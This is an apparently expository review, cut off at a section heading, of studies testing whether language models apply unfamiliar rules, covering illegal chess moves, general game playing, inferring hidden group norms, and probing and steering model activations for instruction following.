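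The rules of chess are the same in all of these positions, so a model that reliably applied them should rarely make an illegal move in any of them. The table shows how often the models made illegal moves.

| Model | Known openings | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
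| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

Each model gave its move in two notations. The OpenAI figures are based on one notation and the rest on the other, so small differences between companies mean little. Claude's figure for randomly placed pieces would be 54.3% without the 200 answers that reached the output limit.

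Pleiss and colleagues regard the rise in illegal moves as their strongest evidence that models fail to apply the rules outside familiar positions. They argue that people behave differently, citing an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan (2023) in which novice and expert players had to detect checks. Replacing the usual chess symbols with letters slowed the players down, but their error rates stayed below 1%. This supports the argument only indirectly, because the players did a simpler task and the experiment changed how the pieces looked, not how they were arranged. No one has tested people on the 1,500 positions.

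The random positions are also harder because the player to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the openings and 3.4% of the positions after random moves. A player in check must deal with it immediately, which rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. Depending on the model, between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves on the random boards were made in check.

Unfamiliarity still seems to matter, at least without much reasoning. When the player was not in check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate was 32.7% in positions reached by random moves and 51.7% in positions with randomly placed pieces. With randomly placed pieces, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in only 0.9% of positions without a check, but in 21.9% of those with one. Its main problem was therefore handling check, rather than applying the rules on unfamiliar boards in general.

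The prompts did not state the rules of chess, so this is not a test of following instructions. It does show why researchers should be cautious when interpreting legal moves in familiar games, since Gemini 3 Flash would have looked almost perfect if the test had contained only openings.

### Listing every legal move

Asking for all the legal moves in a position is a harder test, because a model cannot pass by always choosing a safe move. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) used this test with 35 games from public collections, including checkers, chess and a version of Pac-Man. The prompts gave the rules in a formal language designed for programs that play games they have not seen before. For example, under one tic-tac-toe rule, a player holds a column if that player's mark is in all three of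 its rows, and another rule can then use this result.

The models also had to work out the position that would follow a move. The researchers scored each answer in two ways, one of which gives partial credit:

overlap = items in both the answer and the correct list ÷ items in either

Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, and a model lists 27 of them plus three illegal ones. The overlap is 27 ÷ 33, or about 82%, but the answer does not count as exact. The table below gives the share of exact answers, averaged over the 35 games.

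| Model | Next position | All legal moves | Position after five given moves | Five legal moves of its own, with the final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 83.9% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 69.1% | 59.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 71.1% | 38.9% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 14.1% | 13.3% | 9.6% |

All four models were better at applying a given move than at finding every move the rules allowed. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed exactly the right moves only 15% of the time, although its lists overlapped with the correct ones by 78% on average. It had evidently used many of the rules but missed the consequences of others.

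Errors also accumulated over several moves. If Gemini 2.5 Pro got each new position right 95.6% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get five in a row right about 80% of the time (0.956⁵). The actual figure was 73.4%, perhaps partly because the model also had to work out the starting position. Some errors were in formatting. In one game, the model found the right facts but repeatedly misplaced brackets, which counted as failure.

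### Disguised names and chains of rules

Models may have seen many of these games in training. To test how much the models relied on familiar names, Świechowski and colleagues replaced words such as "cell" and "capture" but kept the rules the same. The replacements were numbered placeholders ("term1", "term2"), unrelated dictionary words such as "chair", and random strings of letters and digits. The table shows exact answers after five given moves.

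| Model | Original names | Numbered placeholders | Dictionary words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 58.3% | 52.3% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |

The paper describes the overall loss as mild. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro with random strings, whose average overlap rose slightly, but not for GPT-OSS, which lost at least three-quarters of its exact answers under every disguise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results are good evidence that it can use the rules without relying on their names. Much of the weaker models' performance seems to have depended on familiar names.

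Dictionary words lowered every model's exact scores the most, perhaps because their ordinary meanings interfered with the rules. Thimmaiah and colleagues found a similar effect when they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, though the effect here was smaller for the strongest model. Unlike + in arithmetic, a word such as "chair" has no usual role in checkers.

Accuracy also tended to be lower in games with longer chains of rules that depended on one another. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation between exact scores and the longest such chain in the rules for new positions was −0.53, so chain length would account for about 28% of the variation in scores between games (0.53²). However, the correlation with the total number of rules for new positions was almost as strong, at −0.49. Thirty-five games are too few to tell which of the two matters more, and games with long chains may be difficult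 for other reasons.

In one error, the Gemini models' expectations overrode the written rules of a trading game called *farmers*. The rules did not say that a player who buys or grows one kind of item loses any other kind, though common sense would suggest it. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this omission when the researchers asked whether the description contained mistakes. But in the main experiments, the Gemini models simulated the game as if the missing rule were there.

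### Writing a program that knows the rules

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn a game's rules into a program instead of applying them itself at every turn. They gave the model the rules, along with records of five sample games, and it wrote a program that lists the legal moves and works out what each move does. The researchers checked the program's output against the sample games and sent any errors back to the model for correction. A standard search method then used the finished program to simulate possible continuations and choose moves.

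The researchers tested ten games, four of which they had invented. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro also chose moves directly, using the same rules and sample games. It had no list of legal moves and forfeited if it failed to provide a valid one. The next table covers the five games in which players can see the whole position.

| Game | Invented for the study | Possible actions | Program's accuracy on new games | Games forfeited when choosing directly |
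|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | no | 9 | 100% | 0 of 200 |
| Connect four | no | 7 | 100% | 3 of 200 |
| Backgammon | no | 1,352 | 99.9% | 200 of 200 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | yes | 36 | 100% | 0 of 200 |
| Generalised chess | yes | 5,555 | 100% | 189 of 200 |

In generalised chess, the same model could write a perfect program but almost never finish a game on its own. The program is strong evidence that the model used the content of the rules, since the program had to predict the results of moves in a game with no published code. But the model still forfeited games because using the rules in this way was not enough for it to produce a valid move every time.

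A model can forfeit most of its games even if most of its moves are legal. If a game required 40 moves from each player, a model with a 93% chance of making a valid move each time would finish only about 5% of its games (0.93⁴⁰). The programs also had an advantage, because the model could correct them after a failed test. The comparison would be fairer if the direct player were told when a move was illegal and allowed to try again.

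The forfeits seem to have depended more on the number of possible actions than on novelty. Gemini 2.5 Pro forfeited every game of backgammon, which is thousands of years old, and none of generalised tic-tac-toe. Most squares are empty for much of a tic-tac-toe game, so a player can make many legal moves by chance. In chess, a random choice from 5,555 possible actions will almost never be legal. Legal-move rates therefore need a chance baseline, as other adherence rates do.

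Writing a program did not always work either. For gin rummy, a card game with complicated scoring, the model's program was only about 75% accurate on new games after 500 attempts to correct it. When the model chose its moves directly, it forfeited almost every game. Part of the problem in this game was translating the rules into code.

### What the written rules contribute

A program's accuracy might come from the sample games rather than the written rules. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) tested this with GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it, adding a tiebreak based on the players' remaining pieces to a small board game but leaving it out of the written description. The models correctly encoded the rules they were given but did not infer the missing one from examples, even when the examples showed relevant positions. This is good evidence that the text determined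 what the models wrote.

A program without the tiebreak could still pass a test based on random games, because the rule decided only 2.5% of them. It decided about half of the games between competent players. An agent using the incomplete program scored 40.4% against an opponent that used the real rules, compared with 49.5% when both used the real rules. Aguilar Martín expresses the risk from such an omission as follows:

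danger = cost in play × (1 − p)ᴺ

Here p is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of games in the test. The chance of missing this tiebreak is about 88% with five games (0.975⁵) and about 8% with 100. A perfect score on a few random games is therefore weak evidence that a program contains every rule. Lehrach and colleagues used a better test for the programs in the earlier study: 100 new games that included players who used search.

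### Generated games and current models

Researchers can also have a language model invent the games. Verma, Huang and colleagues built gg-bench, described in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025), by having OpenAI's o1 write the rules and code for 1,000 two-player games. They kept 126 that worked properly and that a trained game-playing program could win consistently. In one, players take turns claiming squares in a row of 13. They cannot claim a square next to one already claimed, and the game ends when a player cannot move.

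Language models then played against such trained programs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models that answer without extended reasoning won 7% to 10% of their games, while o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 won 31% to 36%. These low scores are weak evidence of how well the models follow rules, because the prompt listed the valid moves and a model that chose anything else could try again. Most of GPT-4o's failures were ordinary defeats, and only a small share were due to invalid moves.

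*GENSTRAT* by Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) tests newer models on freshly generated two-player card games with betting, hidden cards and extra phases such as auctions. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 games. Their estimated strengths ranged from +0.72 chips per game for GPT-6 Astra to −2.56 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Fable 5.1 scored +0.45, though the ranking among the leading models is uncertain. On 27 games for which the researchers could calculate perfect play, the strongest models did about as well as perfect play guarantees.

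These results suggest that current models can use complicated new rules to choose good moves. A model that ignored what the cards were worth in a given game would probably not play so well. But the prompt again listed the legal moves, so the results do not show how often GPT-6 Astra would break the rules if it had to work out the legal moves itself. Lucca's list shows how much listing the legal moves can matter, at least for small models.

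Another approach is to change the rules during play. *Baba is LLM* (2025) uses the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which word blocks on the board spell out the current rules. If the blocks read "wall is stop", walls are obstacles, but pushing one of the blocks away cancels the rule. A model has to check which rules apply after each move. Larger models such as GPT-4o did better than small ones but still had difficulty reasoning about the changes.

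### How new an invented game is

Invented games usually have familiar parts. Hexfolk borrows from a popular genre of games about exploring and conquering territory, and the games in *GENSTRAT* belong to the same family as poker. One gg-bench game gives players four spells that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. Lehrach and colleagues count a game as new if its source code is not on the internet, so a new game can still resemble chess or tic-tac-toe.

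Verma and colleagues checked the originality of their games with software that detects copied code. The typical game's closest match had a similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.72 for known examples of plagiarism. But they compared the games only with one another, so the scores are evidence that the games are varied. They don't measure how much the games differ from those in a model's training data.

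Whether familiar parts of a new game are a problem depends on what a study is testing. Shadarevian and colleagues want to measure how a model uses general knowledge of strategy, and they note that a new game still allows this while preventing the model from remembering the solution. In a test of rule-following, familiar parts can make success less informative, because a model may know that players take turns or that a higher card wins without reading the rules. They can also make failure more likely if the new game changes a rule the model already knows.

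Researchers could measure both effects by using positions where the invented game and the familiar game it resembles allow different moves. Suppose a chess variant doesn't let knights capture, and in one position a knight could take an undefended queen under ordinary rules. A model that relies on ordinary chess would probably take the queen. Researchers could then present the same position with invented names for the pieces. This would help show whether the model's knowledge of chess had caused the error, much as replacing + with ◇ does for arithmetic.

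## Invented etiquettes that models must infer

Someone who joins a workplace or an online forum has to learn many of its unwritten rules by watching the other members and noticing what they object to. Researchers have put language models in this position by inventing an etiquette, applying it to everyone else in a group and checking whether the model picks it up.

### Silly rules

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if obeying it has no direct material effect on anyone else. A speed limit is an important rule because slower driving makes other people safer. A dress code that requires a head covering is silly in this sense. Other people may take offence and punish someone who goes out without one, but the bare head doesn't directly affect them in any material way.

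Groups can still care a lot about silly rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example from an ethnography of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, and they smoke the feathers as well as the wood, which seems to have no practical use. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. Yet the group mocks the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers.

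One possible reason for keeping such rules is that they show whether members are still willing to punish violations. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, belonging to a group pays only if more than half of its members punish violations of important rules. Each member estimates this share from what it has seen:

estimated share = punishers seen ÷ (punishers seen + non-punishers seen)

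A member that starts with counts of 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers estimates that 60% of the group punishes, and seeing one more non-punisher lowers this only to 59%. After a shock to its confidence, the member starts with counts of 1.2 and 0.8. Its estimate is still 60%, but one non-punisher now lowers it to 40%, which makes leaving look attractive. Silly rules provide extra observations without the risk of a real loss. When they governed 90% of interactions and enforcing them was a small burden, about 75% of the simulated groups survived such a shock. When enforcing them was a large burden, they made groups more likely to collapse. The simulation shows that this mechanism could work, but doesn't show that it explains any real custom. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

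Like other arbitrary rules, an invented silly rule suits this test because neither common sense nor knowledge of real manners would lead a model to it.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone. Most of the invented etiquettes in these experiments are explicit in this sense, since each can be stated in one sentence, but the newcomer is not told the rule.

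### A debate with a hidden norm

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, wrote 48 norms for a group of models that debate difficult multiple-choice questions. They based 38 on the kind of rule found in IFEval, such as including a check mark or using the word "true" exactly twice. The other ten use made-up words, such as beginning with "gramblix" or replacing "and" with "drendal". (The paper's own illustration, "brimble" for "because", is not on its list.)

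Two copies of GPT-5 Nano follow the norm, which the newcomer, Gemma 3 4B, must infer. If the newcomer's latest message satisfies the norm, the two copies share their answers and reasoning, which makes the newcomer more accurate. If not, they reply "No response." Each run has 50 questions with three rounds of discussion. The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often as the run continues.

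Wynn and colleagues regard any compliance as evidence of learning, because they expect the norms to be absent from training data. This is convincing for "gramblix" but less so for some of the other norms. In their table of individual norms, writing at least three paragraphs has the highest rate, 65.8%, but many ordinary answers would do that anyway. Including the ± symbol comes next at 65.4% and is much better evidence of learning.

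### Memory alone and added modules

In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%, and it seldom followed the norms. Even a version that used Claude Sonnet largely failed. Wynn and colleagues then added modules that rewrite the newcomer's message before the others see it.

| Module | Evidence it uses | What it does |
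|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | the others' past debates | edits the message to match them, without stating a rule |
| Infer and edit | the others' past debates | describes the norm, then edits the message to fit |
| Contrastive | accepted messages and the newcomer's refused ones | looks for the difference, states a rule and revises it |
| Theory of mind | messages from both sides and its own past guesses | guesses what each member believes the norm is, then states a rule |

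The modules followed the norms much more often. Direct edit was the most reliable, averaging 61.4%. Infer and edit reached 63.3% with Gemma 4 31B but only 11.9% with GPT-5 Nano and 5.9% with Qwen3 8B, perhaps because one wrong description spoils every later edit. These rates include the early questions, when the newcomer had seen little, so they probably understate how well it did by the end.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory is not enough and that a model needs a component built for learning norms. However, the two versions also had different instructions. The memory version's prompt described the record only as memories of past discussions and encouraged the newcomer to restart the conversation if the others were unwilling to engage. It did not mention a norm. The modules' prompts told the model to match the group's way of communicating or to look for a hidden rule. The newcomer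 with memory alone may therefore have failed because its prompt did not indicate that there was a rule to find. Adding one sentence about a hidden rule to that prompt would test this.

The newcomer's failures are also limited evidence, because a model with 4 billion parameters might break some of these norms even if the prompt stated them. Once a module is added, a different and often larger model reads the debates and edits the message, so the results mostly measure that model. Gemma 4 31B averaged 68.5% across the modules, about twice the average for Qwen3 8B (35.8%) or GPT-5 Nano (34.5%).

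### Which norms were hard

The next table gives averages across the modules and models. Some of the categories overlap.

| Kind of norm | Example | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small insertion | include a check mark | 60.8% |
| Made-up word in a fixed place | begin with "gramblix" | about 45% |
| Minimum count | use "correct" at least twice | 41.8% |
| Property of the whole message | write fewer than 30 words | 31.7% |
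| Made-up word as a substitute | write "drendal" for "and" | 30.1% |
| Exact count | use "true" exactly twice | 17.2% |

The order is similar for stated rules, where models are also worse at exact counts than at insertions. A low rate for "true" may therefore mean either that the model inferred the norm but miscounted, or that it never inferred the norm.

Some of the differences have little to do with the kind of norm. With Qwen3 8B, direct edit followed the norm of beginning messages with "gramblix" 62.0% of the time, but followed the same norm with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. The contrastive module's editing prompt required plain text "with no special characters", although many of the norms required a symbol or an emoji. This contradiction may explain some of the module's many scores of zero.

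### Copying irrelevant habits

A newcomer that writes "gramblix" might be following a rule or just copying a word it has seen. To tell which, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members of the group habits that the group did not enforce. For example, the norm might be to include a lightning-bolt emoji, while some members also used a star or the words "side" or "velmish". A newcomer that understands what the group enforces needs to include only the lightning bolt.

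Psychologists call copying unnecessary actions over-imitation, which is common in young children. Wynn and colleagues measured it as the share of interactions in which the newcomer copied at least one of the habits. Modules that followed the norm more often also copied more habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. Modules that paid attention to refusals copied somewhat less.

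Comparing the two rates exaggerates the problem, because there were several habits to copy but only one norm to follow. If a model adopted the norm and each of three habits half of the time, independently, it would follow the norm in 50% of messages but copy at least one habit in about 88% (1 − 0.5³). The prompt for direct edit also instructed the model to match the communication patterns in the transcripts, so copying was required.

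The modules' written descriptions are clearer evidence that they confused norms with habits. In one case, the theory-of-mind module described a rule that every message must contain the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish", which mixed the real norm with the habits. In another, the contrastive module missed the real norm, a star, and described "velmish" as the rule.

Copying everything can be a sensible precaution when it has no drawback, so Wynn and colleagues also added one. They limited messages to 200 words and gave the group habits that used up many of those words, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. They told both the newcomer and the module about the limit. Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly all modules and models, and for Gemma 4 31B both fell by more than half. In an experiment by Keupp and colleagues (2016), by contrast, preschool children copied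 fewer pointless actions when copying had a drawback.

Wynn and colleagues infer from these drops that the models kept copying the habits. That is plausible, but the sonnets and long lists in the others' messages might also have made the norm harder to notice. Counting how many newcomers wrote sonnets would give more direct evidence of copying.

### Stating the norm outright

A model that breaks a hidden norm may have failed to infer it or failed to follow it. If the prompt states the norm, only the second explanation remains. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model with norms hidden and with norms stated.

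In their simulation, a newcomer and five to nine other agents move around a grid that represents a place such as a café. The newcomer has tasks to complete, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. One of 50 arbitrary norms applies, and any agent that breaks it gets a red X that everyone can see. After 200 steps, the newcomer can no longer revise its written belief about the norm, which goes into its prompt for a series of tests. To pass a test, the newcomer has to complete its tasks without breaking the norm. In a separate condition, the model received the true norm instead. The table shows pass rates for GPT-5.6 Sol in a familiar layout.

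| Kind of norm | Example | Norm stated | Norm inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | leave only by the left door | 100% | 69.4% |
| Procedure | move only on even-numbered turns | 84.8% | 45.5% |
| Coordination | queue in a zigzag | 91.7% | 20.8% |
| Allocation | use the door for your shirt colour | 84.8% | 48.5% |
| All | | 90.7% | 44.0% |

The inferred score falls 56 points short of perfect, and the shortfall divides as follows:

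100 − 44.0 = (100 − 90.7) + (90.7 − 44.0) = 9.3 + 46.7

About 9 points come from tests that the model failed even when it was told the norm, and about 47 from having to infer the norm. The difference is clearest with queues, where the model could usually join a zigzag queue when told to but seldom worked out the required shape by watching.

The 90.7% is also good evidence that the model followed the content of the norm, because the score cannot come from choosing the shortest route. Li and colleagues arranged every test so that the shortest route broke the norm, and a planning program that did not know the norm never passed.

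Claude Opus 5 scored 55.3% at inferring norms, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. People scored 88.0%, but this figure uses the best performance on each norm, so it shows that people could learn the norms but doesn't measure how well a typical person would do.

### How models looked for the norm

The models' beliefs about the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after another agent broke it, and hardly at all after they watched agents comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not come within six squares of anyone from another group. It saw other agents do this 173 times without a penalty, which should have ruled the idea out, but it revised this belief only after it received a penalty itself.

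Over-imitation was much less of a problem in this setting. Li and colleagues took the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and also gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still passed every test on six of the norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. These norms were already easy for the model, and a red X identifies a violation more clearly than "No response." does, but the result suggests that the indiscriminate copying in the debates is not a general property of language models.

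Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Its pass rate rose from zero to at most 13.7%, about seven of 51 tests, and the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) tested hidden norms that contradict real manners. They reversed 15 human norms. For example, "Pay respect to seniors in all situations" became a rule to respect children instead. Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, talked to a character who expected this behaviour, and a larger model scored each conversation from −1 (broke the norm) to 1 (followed it). The average score was −0.42 without memory. It rose to −0.03 when Gemma wrote down the norms after each conversation and could consult its notes in the next.

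Memory clearly helped more here than in the debates, although the model was still far from reliable and there were only 15 scenarios. Memory probably helped more in part because the prompt told the model to look for norms. This fits the idea that the newcomer in the debates lacked a reason to search, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

Finding a norm did not guarantee following it. In the main experiment, which used real norms from five countries, Liu and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the models' notes were to the true norms. In both the Qwen and Gemma families, the larger and smaller models' notes were about equally close to the true norms by this measure. After taking notes, the larger Gemma model usually followed the norms better than the smaller one, while the two Qwen models did about equally well. The measure is crude, because "respect seniors" and "respect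 children" may count as similar even though they require different behaviour.

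## Evidence from inside the model

The experiments described so far judge a model by what it writes or does, but a model can produce the same output by using the rule or by taking a shortcut. Researchers who can see its internal calculations can look there for signs of which one it used.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers update one after another. After the last layer, it converts the activations into a probability for every possible next token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from the activations, such as whether the model will obey a rule. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers (a vector), to see whether the output changes.

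A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) gave chat models the same questions with and without a one-sentence instruction to reason step by step, and found that the instruction produced distinct activations. The 15 extra tokens alone could have caused this difference, whether or not the model acted on the instruction. Steering provides stronger evidence because it changes the activations directly, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that it can show a cause without revealing the whole mechanism.

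A model's abilities also matter, since a model that cannot do a task may have no representation of the instruction to do it. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) therefore scores whether an answer is of the right type, even if it is wrong. For example, a model that answers "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France gets the type right because it names a city. Most of the models gave the right type of answer more than half the time on most tasks.

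For arbitrary rules, it also matters whether a signal contains the rule's content or only a general readiness to comply. A readiness signal could be the same for "begin each paragraph with brimble" and "end each paragraph with brimble", but a signal that contains the content must differ between them.

### A direction that predicts compliance

In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* (2024), Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its response would obey a rule. Each probe finds a direction, a weighted combination of the activations that tends to be higher when the model complies. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.74 to 0.88 on tasks outside the training data, but close to 0.5 on new types of rule.

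This failure is evidence against a general readiness signal, which should have predicted compliance with any rule. The failure may also reflect a general weakness of probes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes that predict whether an answer is correct also fail on tasks very different from their training tasks, and that probes for separate tasks rely on largely different directions.

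Heo and colleagues also steered models by shifting their activations along this direction. This improved compliance slightly more than shifting them in random directions did, and it didn't reduce answer quality. The random directions are a control, like the irrelevant note in Zhu's experiments, so the result is some evidence that the direction affects compliance.

Heo and colleagues found that the direction was related more to how a prompt was phrased than to how hard the task or the rule was. It does not seem to contain the rule itself. Some phrasings may make a rule easier for the model to use, and the probe may be detecting those phrasings. That would also fit the finding that Qwen3.5 models obeyed the same instruction at very different rates when its wording changed.

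A probe for compliance also has the baseline problem that affects IFEval scores. If some prompts lead to comma-free answers whether or not commas are banned, a probe could predict "compliance" by recognising those prompts. Training it to predict the effect of the rule, instead of whether the response passed, would avoid this. A companion paper, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo, 2025), reports that internal states help somewhat in estimating whether a response obeys its instructions, but remain inadequate in more complex cases.

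### Replacing a written rule with a vector

If activations contain a rule's content, adding the right vector should make a model follow a rule that its prompt does not include. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, tested this on four small open models: Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2. They built each vector from pairs of prompts, such as a request for facts about Lionel Messi with and without a rule to answer in JSON:

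v = average of (activations with the rule − activations without the rule)

Averaging over many requests removes most of what is specific to football or any other topic. They scaled v to a length of 1, giving a direction u, and added a multiple of it to the activations x of a new prompt:

steered activations = x + c·u, where c = z − x·u

Here z is the average position along u of prompts that contain the rule. If that average is 8 and the new prompt is at 3, c is 5, which moves the new prompt to the average.

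Without a written rule or a vector, the models satisfied about 10% of IFEval's formatting rules by accident. With the vector, this rose to about 30%. The written rule alone gave between 60% and 90%, depending on the model. The vector therefore reproduced roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the written rule's effect:

(30 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) = 25%

(30 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10) = 40%

Combining the vector with the written rule clearly helped two of the four models. Steering lowered answer quality about as much as adding a written rule did, and it occasionally produced nonsense or repetition.

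The gain without a written rule is good evidence that the vector caused it, because the prompts were the same and only the vector differed. The vectors also seem to contain something specific to each rule. Stolfo and colleagues looked at which tokens each vector made more likely. For the JSON vector, these included opening brackets and the word "JSON", and for the German vector, they included common German words such as "die" and "im".

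The vectors lacked finer details. The vector for ending a response with a particular sentence worked poorly, probably because the sentence differs from prompt to prompt and averaging over many prompts blurs the sentences together. For length, Stolfo and colleagues computed a general vector for brevity and varied its strength. The table shows Phi-3's responses to one request for a film plot.

| Strength of the brevity vector | Sentences | Words |
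|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

At a strength of 20, the vector also made Phi-3 obey written limits of one to five sentences more often. But the same vector was used for all five limits, so it cannot have contained the specific number. It made answers shorter, and a shorter answer is more likely to fall within any upper limit.

Rules that require a certain word needed a separate vector for each word, computed from only 20 example prompts. These vectors worked, but they may only make the word more likely, as priming does. A harder test would compute one vector from "begin each paragraph with brimble" and another from "end each paragraph with brimble", then add each to prompts with no rule. If the first vector put the word at the start of paragraphs and the second put it at the end, the vectors would have to contain the placement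 as well as the word.

None of these vectors can make a model follow an entirely new type of rule, because researchers have to compute each vector from examples of the rule. However, vectors from the post-trained Gemma models also improved compliance in the corresponding base models, and in the smaller base model they worked better than its own vectors. This suggests that a base model can already act on such a signal and that post-training makes it better at producing the signal.

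### Later work on steering

Stolfo and colleagues' models are more than two years old, and later studies have refined the method more than they have changed the findings. *SAIF* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, to identify what makes up instruction vectors. *RealControlBench* (2026) tests whether steering alone can produce five kinds of output when the prompt contains only the user's question. It notes that inserting an exact string or controlling the type of final sentence can be harder than changing the general form of a response, which fits the trouble Stolfo and colleagues had with closing sentences.

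Another method strengthens a rule that is already in the prompt. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) steers only the stored activations for the rule's own tokens. To make this possible, the researchers rewrote IFEval's prompts to separate the task from the rules, which hardly changed the average score without steering (from 78.3 to 77.5). The method may be useful, but any gain from it cannot show that the steering vector contains the rule, because the prompt already states it.

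*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) comes closest to testing readiness in isolation. The researchers studied how models express values that a prompt asks for and identified what they call a compliance channel, which makes tokens that comply with the prompt more likely. They then strengthened this channel while the models answered IFEval prompts.

| Model | No steering | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
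|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.3% | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.9% | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 29.2% | 30.4% |

If the models had failed because they were not ready to comply, strengthening this channel should have helped. Instead, two of the three models did about half as well, and the third gained less than two points. The researchers conclude that the channel affects how a model expresses behaviour it already has, but does not enable it to satisfy a rule that is hard for it. Steering might also have caused the drops by damaging the text in general, so the experiment is better evidence that strengthening this channel is not enough than that readiness is unimportant.

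### Why forbidding a word can prompt it

Stolfo and colleagues computed a vector from prompts that forbade a word, but adding it to the model's activations unexpectedly made the word more likely. They got better results by computing a vector for including the word and subtracting it. The activations produced by the ban evidently contained a strong trace of the word itself, at least at the point where the team measured them.

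Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied such bans in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. The test had 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer, including facts, idioms and some surreal sentences. The baseline prompt asked for exactly one English word. The other version added an instruction not to use the expected word, such as "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Rana collected 16 answers to each question under the ban, or 40,000 in total.

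About 23% of the answers contained the forbidden word. This average depends on the choice of questions, because the violation rate rose with P₀, the probability that the model would begin its answer with the word if it were allowed.

| P₀ | Questions | Answers with the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| below 20% | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 20% to 40% | 165 | 14.1% |
| 40% to 60% | 146 | 21.4% |
| 60% to 80% | 282 | 21.9% |
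| 80% or more | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana summarises the trend with a logistic curve:

Pr(violation) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀))

The curve gives about 5% when P₀ is 0 and 45% when P₀ is 1. The curve describes the averages well but doesn't explain most of the variation between questions.

The ban had a large effect in the last row of the table, even though it looks least effective there. Without the ban, the model would have given the forbidden word at least 80% of the time, so the ban lowered the violation rate by at least 36 percentage points. In the first row, the ban could have prevented very few violations, because the model seldom chose the word anyway.

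Rana then compared the 624 of 2,500 questions where the model's most likely answer broke the ban with the rest. Among questions with a P₀ of at least 80%, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 90 points when it worked and 19 points when it failed. Where P₀ was below 20%, the ban lowered the probability by two points when it worked but raised it by 41 points when it failed.

Part of this contrast follows from how Rana defined failure. A word with a probability below 20% usually has to become more likely before it can be the model's top answer, so the rise in these cases is hardly a separate finding, although Rana treats it as one. The more informative result is that in 62 of the 1,004 questions with a low P₀, a word the model would rarely have used became its most likely answer after the prompt forbade it.

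### Testing the proposed mechanisms

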